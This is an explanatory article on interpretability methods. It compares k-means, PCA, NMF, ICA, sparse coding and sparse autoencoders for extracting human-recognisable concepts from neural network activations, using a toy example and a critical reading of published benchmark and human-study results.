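# Comparing NMF, PCA, ICA, k-means and sparse coding for finding interpretable concepts

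## How can five different methods be solving the same problem?

Concept extraction is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. It aims to describe a network's internal state, a long list of unlabelled numbers, in terms a person can recognise, such as "rabbit ear" or "grass". Researchers have borrowed several older statistical techniques to do this: k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse coding, which now mostly takes the form of a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). These techniques come from different fields, and textbooks describe them very differently, but *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the concept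 extraction methods then in use all solve the same minimisation problem under different constraints on the answer.

### Activations, concepts and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. Many networks apply a function called ReLU to the new list, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the activation holds only zeros and positive numbers.

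Reading an activation one number at a time rarely helps, because a single number often rises for several unrelated things. Most work therefore looks for directions, which are fixed patterns across all the numbers. In this literature, a concept is a direction meant to match something a person can recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumption behind this approach, called the linear representation hypothesis. If it holds, adding the direction to an activation pushes the network's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto the direction measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Experiments that steer a model by adding a single direction support the hypothesis for many concepts, but other experiments have found representations that no single direction captures. The survey treats the hypothesis as a useful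 approximation in some settings, not as a law.

A good concept is harder to define. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) instead sets three requirements. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own, and the same thing to different people. They should resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also matter for the network's prediction, as the police logo does for recognising a police van.

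None of these requirements appears in the mathematics below. All five methods look for directions that can be used to rebuild the activations, and people then check whether the directions mean anything. Importance also needs a separate calculation. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass, which may help describe a network's activations for pictures of St Bernards without helping the network recognise the dog.

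### The shared problem

Suppose a layer produces p numbers per input, and a researcher records its activations for n inputs. Stack them as the rows of a matrix A, with n rows and p columns. The researcher wants a dictionary of k directions, the atoms, which form the columns of a second matrix V. A third matrix, U, holds the codes: the entry in row i and column j tells how much of atom j goes into activation i. Each activation should then be close to a weighted sum of atoms, and the shared problem is to choose U and V so as to

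minimise ||A − UVᵀ||²

where the bars mean: take the difference between each recorded number and its reconstruction, square it, and add up all the squares. This sum is the squared reconstruction error. The step from codes back to activations is linear in every one of the methods, which is a deliberate choice, since a weighted sum is about the simplest recipe a person can read.

Without constraints, the problem does not determine the atoms. *Generalized Low Rank Models* (Udell, Horn and colleagues, 2014) explains why. If the atoms of any solution are mixed together with an invertible matrix and the mixing is undone in the codes, the product is unchanged. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore fit equally well, so a low error cannot show that a dictionary is the right one. The choice among them depends on the constraints.

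| Method | Constraint on the codes U | Constraint on the atoms V |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | one 1 per input, otherwise zeros | none |
| PCA | none | orthogonal, length one |
| NMF | no negative numbers | no negative numbers |
| Sparse coding | few non-zero numbers per input | length at most one |
| SAE | few non-zero numbers per input, computed by a trained encoder | usually length one |
| ICA | uncorrelated, as independent and non-Gaussian as possible | none, or orthogonal once the data are whitened |

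Fel and colleagues' 2023 formula covers k-means, PCA, NMF and the SAE, and ICA can be added naturally. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014), the textbook treatment on which the formula rests, already writes ICA as a factorisation of the same kind. The software library *Interpreto* (2025) also offers ICA for language models alongside the other methods. Udell and colleagues trace unified accounts of matrix factorisation in statistics back to 2001, with ICA included from 2002. The application to concepts inside networks was new in 2023.

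A toy example shows how much the constraints matter. Each activation in a layer has three numbers, and images can contain two parts: an ear, which adds (2, 1, 0) to the activation, and grass, which adds (0, 1, 2). We use four images, containing neither part, only the ear, only the grass, and both. Their activations are (0, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). We test whether each method recovers the ear and the grass. We also measure the relative error, ||A − UVᵀ|| divided by ||A||, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction of all zeros.

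### What each constraint forces

K-means has the tightest constraint. Every input gets exactly one atom, at full strength, and the atom is the centre (average) of all the activations that share it. The usual algorithm alternates between assigning each activation to its nearest centre and recomputing the centres. ACE, the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, uses k-means. It cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, resizes them, runs them through the network, clusters the resulting activations and discards segments far from their cluster's centre. Unlike earlier methods, ACE doesn't need a person to name each concept and supply labelled examples.

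In the toy world, k-means with two clusters leaves a relative error of 0.48. One optimal solution groups the empty image with the ear image and the grass image with the image of both, giving centres (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 1.5, 2). This separates the images by whether they contain grass, regardless of ears. An equally good solution separates them by ears instead, so the result depends on where the algorithm starts. In neither solution does a centre equal a part.

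PCA puts no constraints on the codes but requires the atoms to be at right angles, and it orders them by how much variance they explain. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no set of k atoms, even without that constraint, gives a lower squared error, and the singular value decomposition (SVD) computes the solution directly. By contrast, finding the exact optimum for k-means or NMF is computationally intractable in general, and in practice their algorithms find a good solution near the starting point.

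With two atoms, PCA reproduces all four toy images without error. Ignoring length, its atoms are (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The ear image is their sum, the grass image is their difference, and the image of both is twice (1, 1, 1). The first atom therefore represents the ear and grass together, and the second represents the ear minus the grass. These atoms are a good coordinate system for the toy world, but neither one represents the ear or the grass alone, so a person looking for the parts would not find them in the dictionary.

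NMF forbids negative numbers in both the codes and the atoms. An atom can then only add to an activation, never cancel what another atom has added, and this pushes the atoms towards being parts. Two concept extraction methods, ICE and CRAFT, use NMF. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which factorises the activations at each image position separately, and also tested PCA and k-means in the same framework. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) runs crops of images through the network and averages over positions before factorising, so grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as one concept. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the atoms and finds the codes by solving a small non-negative least-squares problem.

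Given two atoms, NMF recovers the ear and the grass, and no other solution fits the four images exactly, apart from changes in scale and order. An exact fit requires both atoms to be mixtures of the two parts, and NMF doesn't allow negative numbers in an atom. A negative amount of grass would make the third number negative, and a negative amount of ear would make the first number negative, so neither atom can contain a negative amount of either part. The image of an ear alone can therefore only come from an atom that is the ear itself, and the same goes for grass.

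However, this argument depends on the zeros in the parts. If the parts were (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), the atoms (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) would fit the images equally well without negative numbers, so NMF could return either pair. Non-negativity identifies the parts when each part has a zero where the other has a positive number. ReLU layers help by producing many zeros, but Barez and colleagues say NMF gives a unique answer only under added assumptions.

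Many newer networks, including the transformers behind language models, have layers with some negative activations, so plain NMF does not apply to those layers. Semi-NMF still requires the codes to be nonnegative but allows negative numbers in the atoms.

Sparse coding limits how many atoms can be active for each input. Some versions set a hard limit. The common version adds a penalty to the squared error, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the codes. It also caps the length of the atoms, because otherwise shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Since each input uses only a few atoms, the dictionary can be large, and it is often overcomplete, with more atoms than the activation has dimensions. This is useful if networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, a conjecture known as superposition.

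If the toy world has three atoms and only one can be active per image, the reconstruction is exact, but the dictionary is ear, grass and a separate atom (2, 2, 2) for the two together. In the penalised version, the separate atom also gives a lower penalty. With atoms of length one, the code for an image of both adds up to about 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 when built from the parts and 3.46 with the separate atom. This holds in general, because the length of a sum of two vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. An atom for a combination is worth having whenever the dictionary has room and the combination is common enough.

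An SAE has the same objective as sparse coding but computes the codes differently. Classical sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every input, which is too slow for the many millions of activations from a language model. An SAE instead trains an encoder, usually a single layer followed by a ReLU or a similar cut-off, that computes all the codes in one pass. In the toy world, where each activation is (a₁, a₂, a₃), the encoder needs three units: (a₁ − a₃)/2 for the ear alone, (a₃ − a₁)/2 for grass alone, and a₂ − 1 for both, each set to zero when negative. On the four images, these units give exactly the sparse codes above.

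On real activations, a single encoder layer may be too simple to find the best sparse code. Barez and colleagues describe this as accepting possibly suboptimal sparsity in exchange for fast inference. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) stress in *Archetypal SAE* that SAEs scale well because they train in batches with standard deep learning tools, though repeated runs can produce quite different dictionaries. The SAE in the 2023 formula was more modest than today's. Its three-layer encoder ended in ten units, so its dictionary had ten atoms and was far from overcomplete.

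ICA constrains the statistics of the codes across inputs. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes the procedure for language models in three steps. It first subtracts the average activation. It then whitens the data, rescaling them along suitable directions until the codes are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Finally, it rotates the result to make the distributions of the codes as unlike a Gaussian, or bell curve, as possible. Mairal, Bach and Ponce explain the last step. Once the data are white, making the codes independent amounts to minimizing the sum of their entropies, and the Gaussian has the highest entropy, or least structure, of all distributions with the same variance.

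If all four toy images are equally common, ICA recovers the parts, up to sign and scale. PCA's codes each take three values, the middle one twice as often as either extreme, which is roughly a bell shape. Rotating the whitened data by 45 degrees gives one code for ear or no ear and another for grass or no grass, each taking its two values equally often. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of departure from the bell curve, is 0 for a Gaussian, −1 for PCA's codes and −2 for the rotated ones. ICA doesn't need the zeros that NMF needed, so it would find (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) just as easily.

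If we drop the empty image, every remaining image without an ear has grass, and the true codes for ear and grass have a correlation of −0.5. ICA's codes are always uncorrelated, so ICA cannot recover the parts, no matter how much data it gets. All rotations of the three whitened points also have the same kurtosis score. The result for NMF still holds, because the argument for it doesn't use the empty image.

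### The case for and against each constraint

Fel and colleagues argue that k-means always gives plausible reconstructions. Each reconstruction is a centre in a dense region of real activations, so the rest of the network receives something close to its normal input. An average of real activations need not itself be a real activation, as the toy centres show, but their point is fair when there are many tight clusters. They object that k-means uses only one atom per input, so it can't combine atoms. An image with an ear and grass has to go to the ear cluster, the grass cluster, or a third cluster for the pair.

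They argue that NMF sits in between. Its codes are moderately sparse, with several atoms active at once, so it can describe an image as a composition without using every atom. They relate NMF to k-means through orthogonality. The printed condition, VVᵀ = I, cannot hold when there are fewer atoms than dimensions, but the idea works if applied to the codes instead. Non-negative codes with orthogonal columns cannot overlap, so each input has only one active atom. NMF drops this orthogonality requirement. It also lets atoms lie at less than right angles to each other, which suits a network that packs many concepts into few dimensions.

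Less theory supports the further claim that people understand such atoms better. Mairal, Bach and Ponce report that NMF found interpretable features in pictures of faces but not in patches of natural images, so non-negativity does not always produce recognisable parts from non-negative data.

Sparsity makes concepts easier to interpret because a person can take in three active concepts but not three hundred. Fel and colleagues suspect that a nonlinear step from activation to code may also be essential for good concepts. K-means, NMF and SAEs have such a step, while PCA's is linear. One drawback of sparsity is that it can produce a dedicated atom for "both", which a person would probably describe as two concepts.

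ICA's assumption that concepts occur independently is the easiest to doubt for real images, where ears appear with eyes and grass with sky. Barez and colleagues make this objection and add that classical ICA can find no more directions than there are numbers in the activation. Liu and Han reply in effect that searching for non-Gaussian directions is useful even where independence fails, because a direction that responds to only a few inputs will look non-Gaussian. Mairal, Bach and Ponce note that ICA and sparse coding give very similar results on image patches and coincide under certain limiting conditions. Independence and sparsity may therefore be more similar constraints than the toy world suggests.

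PCA has the strongest guarantee, the lowest possible error, and Fel and colleagues bring the most objections against it. One is that a concept present in every image contributes nothing to the variance. Suppose all the toy images are of rabbits, half showing the ear alone and half the ear with grass. PCA subtracts the average and finds a single direction, (0, 1, 2), which is grass. The ear has vanished into the average. Skipping the subtraction brings it back, but blended with grass. (NMF is not safe here either, because "ear" and "ear with grass" would serve it as atoms just as well as "ear" and "grass".)

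Another objection is that PCA forces concepts to be orthogonal. Late layers pull the activations of one class close together, and there is no reason why the concepts inside such a cluster should be orthogonal, though Fel and colleagues allow that the constraint may be of interest when studying all classes at once. The last objection is that PCA can rebuild activations with negative numbers in them, which a ReLU layer never outputs. In the toy world, removing the atom "everything" from the ear image to test its effect leaves (1, 0, −1), so the later layers must respond to an input unlike any the network could have produced.

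## What did the 2023 experiment measure, and what did it find?

Fel and colleagues tested their arguments about constraints on EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, three networks that sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They applied PCA, k-means and NMF to each network's penultimate layer, the last one before the network computes its class scores. They used a separate dictionary for each class and published averages over the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet whose classes are easy to tell apart.

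The paper reports 16,000 images per class, but the standard ImageNet training set has at most 1,300 per class, so these are probably crops of images, as in CRAFT. The paper also doesn't state how many concepts each method had to find, though the results imply about 20.

### The five scores

The first score is the relative error from the toy example, where 0 is a perfect reconstruction. Three of the other four scores have misleading names or descriptions.

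In the text, sparsity is the share of codes that are not zero, but the table gives the share that are zero, so higher is better. K-means scores 0.95 on every network, which means one code in 20 is non-zero. Since k-means uses exactly one atom per input, this gives the estimate of 20 concepts.

To measure stability, the researchers ran each method several times on different subsets of 1,000 images. They paired the atoms from different runs so that the overall match was as close as possible, then computed the cosine of the angle between the atoms in each pair. Lower scores in the table are better, but atoms that point the same way have a cosine of 1, so the scores are presumably one minus the cosine. If so, a score of 0.08 means that matched atoms have an average cosine of 0.92.

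"FID" normally stands for Fréchet inception distance, which measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones, but here it means the 1-Wasserstein distance between the original activations and their reconstructions. If we picture these as two clouds of points, the score is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud must move to form the other. Moving every activation to its own reconstruction is one way to do this, so the score can't exceed the average reconstruction error when both use the same units. FID and relative error therefore partly measure the same thing. The authors write that k-means has a "low FID" because it collapses the activations onto a few points. They evidently mean a poor score, although low scores are good.

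The last score, OOD (out of distribution), measures how far each reconstruction lies from the nearest original activation. It shows whether the rest of the network would receive something plausible, but a wrong reconstruction can still score well if it is close to another image's activation. The scores for EfficientNetV2 are more than ten times those for MobileNetV2, so OOD is only useful for comparing methods on the same network.

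### Does NMF strike the best balance?

These are the results that Fel and colleagues published, with the best figure in each row in bold.

| Score | Network | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | **0.60** | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| | ResNet50 | **0.54** | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| | MobileNetV2 | **0.73** | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.00 | **0.95** | 0.68 |
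| | ResNet50 | 0.00 | **0.95** | 0.44 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.00 | **0.95** | 0.64 |
| Stability (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | **0.07** | 0.17 |
| | ResNet50 | 0.38 | **0.08** | 0.14 |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | **0.04** | 0.16 |
| FID (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 0.47 | 0.46 | **0.38** |
| | ResNet50 | **0.17** | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | MobileNetV2 | **0.24** | 0.33 | **0.24** |
| OOD (lower is better) | EfficientNetV2 | 2.44 | **1.76** | 1.98 |
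| | ResNet50 | 0.36 | **0.29** | **0.29** |
| | MobileNetV2 | 0.16 | **0.15** | **0.15** |

PCA has the lowest error in every case, as the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees, but its errors are still large. On ResNet50, whose penultimate layer outputs 2,048 numbers, PCA's relative error is 0.54, which means it misses roughly 29% of the activations' squared size. About 20 concepts per class evidently leave out much of what the layer contains.

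The result that most favours NMF is that its constraint reduced accuracy only slightly. Its error was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than PCA's, while the error of k-means was 0.11 to 0.12 higher. NMF was also much sparser than PCA, but still not very sparse. With 20 atoms available, it used six or seven for a typical input on EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2, and on ResNet50 it used about eleven, which is a lot of concepts for a person to keep in mind when looking at one photograph.

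Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF strikes a balance between the other two methods, and they use it for the rest of their paper. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reprints the comparison with the same conclusion. Yet NMF ranks first outright in only one of the fifteen rows and ties for first in three. K-means ranks first outright in seven, including all three for stability, and PCA does so in four.

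The paper gives no rule for weighing the five scores against each other, and which method ranks best depends on that rule. If we rank the three methods in every row, split the ranks when they tie, and average them, k-means comes first with 1.77, followed by NMF with 1.87 and PCA with 2.37. However, k-means wins on sparsity by definition, whatever the network. Without the sparsity rows, NMF leads with 1.83 to k-means' 1.96. PCA's win on error is also guaranteed, and if we drop those rows as well, k-means leads again with 1.61 to NMF's 1.78.

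NMF has the fewest bad results. It never comes last on its own, while PCA does in ten rows and k-means in four. So "balance" is a fair description, but the table doesn't show that NMF is the best method. None of the five scores measures its main advantage over k-means, which is that it can describe one image with several concepts. Someone who needs that ability has a reason to choose NMF regardless of the ranks.

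The table has no error bars, so the smaller gaps, such as the OOD difference of 0.01 on MobileNetV2, could easily be chance. The order of the methods on error, sparsity and stability is more convincing because it is the same on all three networks. PCA is far less stable than the other two, although the cosine score favors atoms without negative numbers, since they can never point in opposite directions.

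### What the table leaves out

The experiment doesn't include ICA, and it reports no scores for the SAE, whose only results are in a figure for the class "rabbit" on ResNet50. The figure shows each method's three most important concepts, with the crops in which each concept is strongest. The caption describes NMF's concepts as particularly interpretable, which is the authors' own judgment of a single class. The human studies they rely on for support come from earlier papers.

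The SAE in the figure also had only ten atoms, which makes it a poor example of the SAEs now in use. The paper's general formula for SAEs caps the number of non-zero codes, but the appendix describes no such cap for this network. It was trained only to minimize squared error, and any zeros in its codes came from the final ReLU. Even if the table had included this SAE, we could have learned little from its scores about large dictionaries with a strict limit on active atoms.

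None of the five scores measures fidelity, which is how closely the network's predictions from the reconstructed activations match its original predictions. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee high fidelity. At the penultimate layer, each class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so an error matters only to the extent that it lines up with the weights. A small error along the weights can change the prediction even when a large error in other directions would not.

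*FACE* (2025) examined this problem for CRAFT and ICE, the two methods based on NMF, using a smaller network, ResNet-34. The test replaced the activations of correctly classified images with their reconstructions. Even when the top class stayed the same, the probabilities across all classes could shift significantly. To reduce this shift, *FACE* adds a penalty to NMF's objective for any difference between the predictions before and after reconstruction. Methods with similar errors in the 2023 table, such as PCA and NMF, could therefore differ in how well they preserve the network's predictions.

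Fel also acknowledges that the work, by design, did not test whether people can understand the extracted features. The five scores measure a dictionary's mathematical properties, and a dictionary could do well on all of them without containing anything a person would recognise.

### Why the last layer?

ACE, ICE and CRAFT all extract concepts from a late layer, with little stated justification. Fel and colleagues tested this choice by repeating the measurements on the outputs of blocks 2 to 5 of ResNet50, and they report a trend in favour of the last block. This supports using a late layer to explain a classifier's decision about a class, but earlier layers may still contain concepts worth finding. Late layers pull the activations of one class together, which should make them easier to reconstruct from a few atoms, and an early layer might need a larger dictionary.

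The second half of the paper, on which concepts matter for a prediction, gives a stronger reason to use the penultimate layer. Attribution methods usually score how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, but Fel and colleagues apply them to the codes. They pass the reconstruction UVᵀ through the rest of the network and measure how the class score responds to changes in each code. Good importance scores should pass three tests: removing concepts in order of importance should lower the class score as fast as possible, adding them in that order should raise it as fast as possible, and the importance of a random group of concepts should predict how much the score drops when the group is removed. At the penultimate layer, each atom adds a fixed amount to the class score per unit of its code, regardless of the other atoms. If the weights for "rabbit" in the toy world are (3, 0, −1), the ear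 adds 6 to the score and the grass subtracts 2. The best order of removal is therefore largest contribution first. Four attribution methods (Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE) rank concepts by this contribution, so they are provably optimal on all three tests. The plain gradient, which ACE and ICE use, leaves out the code, so an atom gets the same importance whether or not the image contains it. The proof requires only that the last step be linear and doesn't depend on the constraints on U or V, so it holds for PCA, k-means, NMF or any other decomposition. However, it applies only to the reconstruction and does not cover the part of the activation that the atoms miss.

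### A later project that chose k-means

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) introduced CAVE, an image classifier designed to be interpretable from the start. Pham, Jesslen and colleagues (2026) published a revised version as *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning*. CAVE builds on an earlier classifier, NOVUM, which represents each class, such as "car", as a simple three-dimensional shape with roughly a thousand learned feature vectors spread over its surface. NOVUM recognises an object by matching image features to these vectors. CAVE replaces each class's vectors with 20 concepts, which it finds by solving the same factorisation problem as the 2023 framework.

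Pham and colleagues compared ways of extracting these concepts and chose k-means, citing its balance of accuracy, sparsity and alignment with the learned features. They also argue that k-means is much easier to interpret than less sparse methods because it assigns each vector to exactly one concept.

CAVE also suits k-means because it matches each image feature to the single most similar concept, much as k-means assigns each activation to one cluster. A cluster centre tends to resemble the vectors it replaces, whereas an NMF atom may resemble a real vector only when added to other atoms.

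Compressing a thousand vectors to 20 centres reduced accuracy very little. When both classifiers used ellipsoids and had each object's true orientation during training, CAVE and NOVUM were both 99.4% accurate on Pascal3D+, a collection of photographs of 12 kinds of object with three-dimensional annotations. On a harder set of images, with unusual weather, shapes and surroundings, CAVE reached 84.0% and NOVUM 82.4%. The main objection to k-means, that it can't combine atoms, is weaker here because each of CAVE's vectors describes one spot on an object's surface, where a single concept may well be enough, while each activation in the 2023 experiment summarised a whole image or crop.

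## Which method finds concepts that people can recognise?

NMF's reputation for finding recognisable concepts comes largely from a human study that Zhang and colleagues ran when they introduced ICE. Later researchers have also tested ICA, SAEs and Semi-NMF, mostly on language models and often with another language model in place of human judges. These tests measure different things. Someone may be able to spot a concept in a new image but not name it, and a concept that is easy to name may be little help in predicting the network's output, or may play no part in its computation.

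### Matching a concept to an image

Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three settings. Each participant saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five candidate concepts from the same class the region belonged to. Five example images illustrated each candidate. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

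All three methods used ten concepts per class, and the candidates were the five with the most weight in the class score. The researchers treated k-means as a stand-in for ACE. Participants also rated how confident they were.

| Network and images | Measure | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Correct matches | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| | Confidence | 77.7% | 75.6% | 78.3% |
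| Inception-V3, ImageNet | Correct matches | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| | Confidence | 69.3% | 75.1% | 76.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | Correct matches | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |
| | Confidence | 79.5% | 75.0% | 61.1% |

NMF beat PCA in every setting (p < 0.001), but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), the one network on which k-means did no better than PCA. With about 17 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from clustering, and the data support no stronger claim.

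On ImageNet, people who saw PCA's concepts chose wrongly about 60% of the time, but were as confident as those who saw other methods' concepts. Ratings of understanding and satisfaction also barely differed between methods. Asking people whether they understand an explanation is evidently a poor substitute for testing them.

The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%. People shown meaningless concepts would often score that low, so the exclusions probably raised PCA's average more than the other methods'. The choice of example images probably lowered PCA's average. The examples were the images with the highest codes for each atom, so participants saw only the positive end, but PCA's codes can also be strongly negative, as with the "ear minus grass" atom in the toy world.

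Zhang and colleagues also measured fidelity, which is missing from Fel and colleagues' table. They replaced the activations in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 with each method's reconstructions, then checked how often the predicted class stayed the same and how much the score for the true class changed. They compared the methods at equal numbers of concepts, from 5 to 50, on 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and k-means did worst. With at least 30 concepts, classifying from the PCA or NMF reconstructions lowered accuracy by 2–5%.

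So the method whose concepts people matched worst was the most faithful to the network. Zhang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Some of PCA's directions point towards negative values, which a ReLU layer never outputs. The k-means centres point in sensible directions, but two clusters can lie in the same direction at different distances from zero, so two concepts represent the same thing. NMF needs only one atom for that direction and records the distance in the code. They illustrate this explanation with a drawing of "mouth" and "eyes" but don't test it. It does agree with the toy example.

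### Naming a concept

Participants in the same study also described each candidate concept in one or two words. Zhang and colleagues converted the descriptions to word vectors and measured how similar they were across participants. On the two ImageNet networks, the methods did not differ significantly. On birds, NMF and k-means both scored 0.70, significantly higher than PCA's 0.59. Naming separated the methods less clearly than matching did, perhaps because word vectors for different body parts are fairly similar.

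For ICA, the evidence on naming comes from language models, where earlier work found it less interpretable than SAEs. Liu and Han argue that this was partly due to poor fitting. They point to a baseline that used FastICA, the usual ICA algorithm, from the general-purpose software library scikit-learn. A few tokens (words or pieces of words) produce far larger activations than the rest, which makes fitting slow and unstable. The standard stopping rule also requires every component to stop changing, so a few slow ones can cause the whole layer to be discarded.

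Liu and Han made three changes to the original procedure. They scaled every activation to length one before fitting. If the strict rule failed, they accepted the layer once 95% of its components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable. If that failed too, they halved the number of components and tried again. They tested the first two changes on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, using a million activations. The original procedure succeeded on two layers. Scaling raised this to eight and the looser rule added two more, so most of the improvement came from better fitting rather than a lower standard.

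They then drew 150 components at random, 50 each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each component, an expert annotator studied the text that activated it most strongly, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences to test the label. One component in GPT-2 Small, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner. The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those 127 labels on fresh sentences, supported 121 and partly supported the other six.

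These figures are high, but we can't compare them with the 74% that NMF reached on ResNet50, because the annotators were experts who could revise a label until it fitted, whereas participants in the ICE study had one attempt at each image. Liu and Han also didn't test SAEs or PCA with the same procedure, so the audit shows that people can name ICA's concepts, but not that ICA's concepts are easier to name than those from other methods.

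Many of the labels are also narrow. Annotators classed 54 of the components as responding mainly to particular words, such as "after", and another 33 as responding to short phrases. The more non-Gaussian a component was, the less context it tended to need (the correlations ranged from −0.41 to −0.50), and Liu and Han suggest that this makes such components easy to explain from examples. Since ICA is designed to find non-Gaussian components, it may have done well partly because it favours concepts that are simple to name.

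A plausible name can also be wrong. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs, labelled one atom in Gemma as positive affirmations and encouragement. Liu and Han found that the atom scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's interests and 77.0 when they changed the woman to a man. On a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games, it scored 40.75. The atom seems to track something about gender that isn't in the label.

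Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, automated the testing of concept labels. They applied Semi-NMF to the MLP layers of language models, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In most experiments they used 100 atoms and kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in each, so that every concept was a small group of neurons. GPT-4o-mini described each atom from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. The score is the logarithm of a ratio: the atom's average similarity to the sentences that fitted, divided by its average similarity to those that didn't.

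In most layers, more than three quarters of the atoms scored above zero. Among the layers tested in Llama 3.1 8B, the average score ranged from 0.48 in the last to 2.99 in the first. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical ratio ranged from about 1.6 to 20, so the descriptions worked far better in some layers than in others.

Semi-NMF did about as well as large public SAEs on this test, and better than SAEs with the same number of atoms trained on the same text. That text was only 200 sentences, whereas public SAEs train on billions of tokens. Shafran and colleagues report that their small SAEs were hard to train, with atoms that were active too often or never. The result therefore favours Semi-NMF when data are scarce. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at larger scale are still limited.

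### Predicting what the model will do

An explanation should help its reader predict what the model will do. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations do this, using language models as the readers because comparing so many methods with enough people would have been too expensive. They extracted concepts from the penultimate layers of classifiers that sort biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. All classes shared one dictionary, unlike in ICE.

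The reader, GPT-4o-mini in most runs, first received a description of the task and the most important concepts for each class. In the simpler of two formats, each concept appeared as the few words that activated it most strongly. In some versions, the reader then saw 20 texts with the classifier's predictions. Finally, it predicted the classifier's output on new texts without any explanation. Half of the texts were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a reader could not do well just by giving each text its correct class.

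Accuracy is only comparable within the same setting, so Poché and colleagues ranked each method by how many other methods it beat or tied in at least half of the settings. They included two baselines, one that treated each number in the activation as a concept and one that gave no explanation. SVD here is essentially PCA without subtracting the average.

| Method | Biographies | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Tweets | All settings |
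|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAE | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ICA | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Single numbers as concepts | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| No explanation | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| PCA | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| SVD | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

NMF ranked first on all four datasets, and PCA ranked below giving no explanation on three of them. The ranking of the other methods is less clear. On IMDB, for example, readers did better with no explanation than with concepts from an SAE or ICA.

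NMF's first place is also based on fewer models than the other methods' ranks. Poché and colleagues could run NMF only on two classifiers that they had modified by adding a ReLU and retraining. NMF came first on one of these and tied with ICA for second on the other, behind single numbers. On the three unmodified classifiers, SAEs and ICA took the top two places. NMF also came first in a smaller experiment on the modified classifiers with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the readers, although its lead over single numbers was not significant for every reader.

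The researchers chose the best dictionary size for each method on each dataset, from 3 to 500 concepts, so the number of concepts differed between methods. They showed readers only the concepts above a threshold of importance. This is a reasonable way to compare the methods at their best, but it can't separate the effect of a constraint from the effect of dictionary size.

Explanations helped only when the researchers hid the class names, replacing names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini seems to have ignored the concepts and classified the texts itself. The simple lists of words worked better overall than labels written by a more capable model. Poché and colleagues suspect that the main bottleneck is now conveying what a concept means.

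The researchers attribute the success of NMF and SAEs to codes that are sparse and never negative. ICA's codes have neither property, yet it tied with SAEs overall, so this can't fully explain the results. SAEs and ICA may also deserve better ranks. The SAE was an older design, which the researchers say probably lowered its results, and their ICA was the scikit-learn version with default settings, the kind of baseline that Liu and Han criticise. People may also rank the methods differently from language models.

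### Changing the model

A concept can help a reader predict a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use that concept. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the concept's strength inside the model and see how the output changes.

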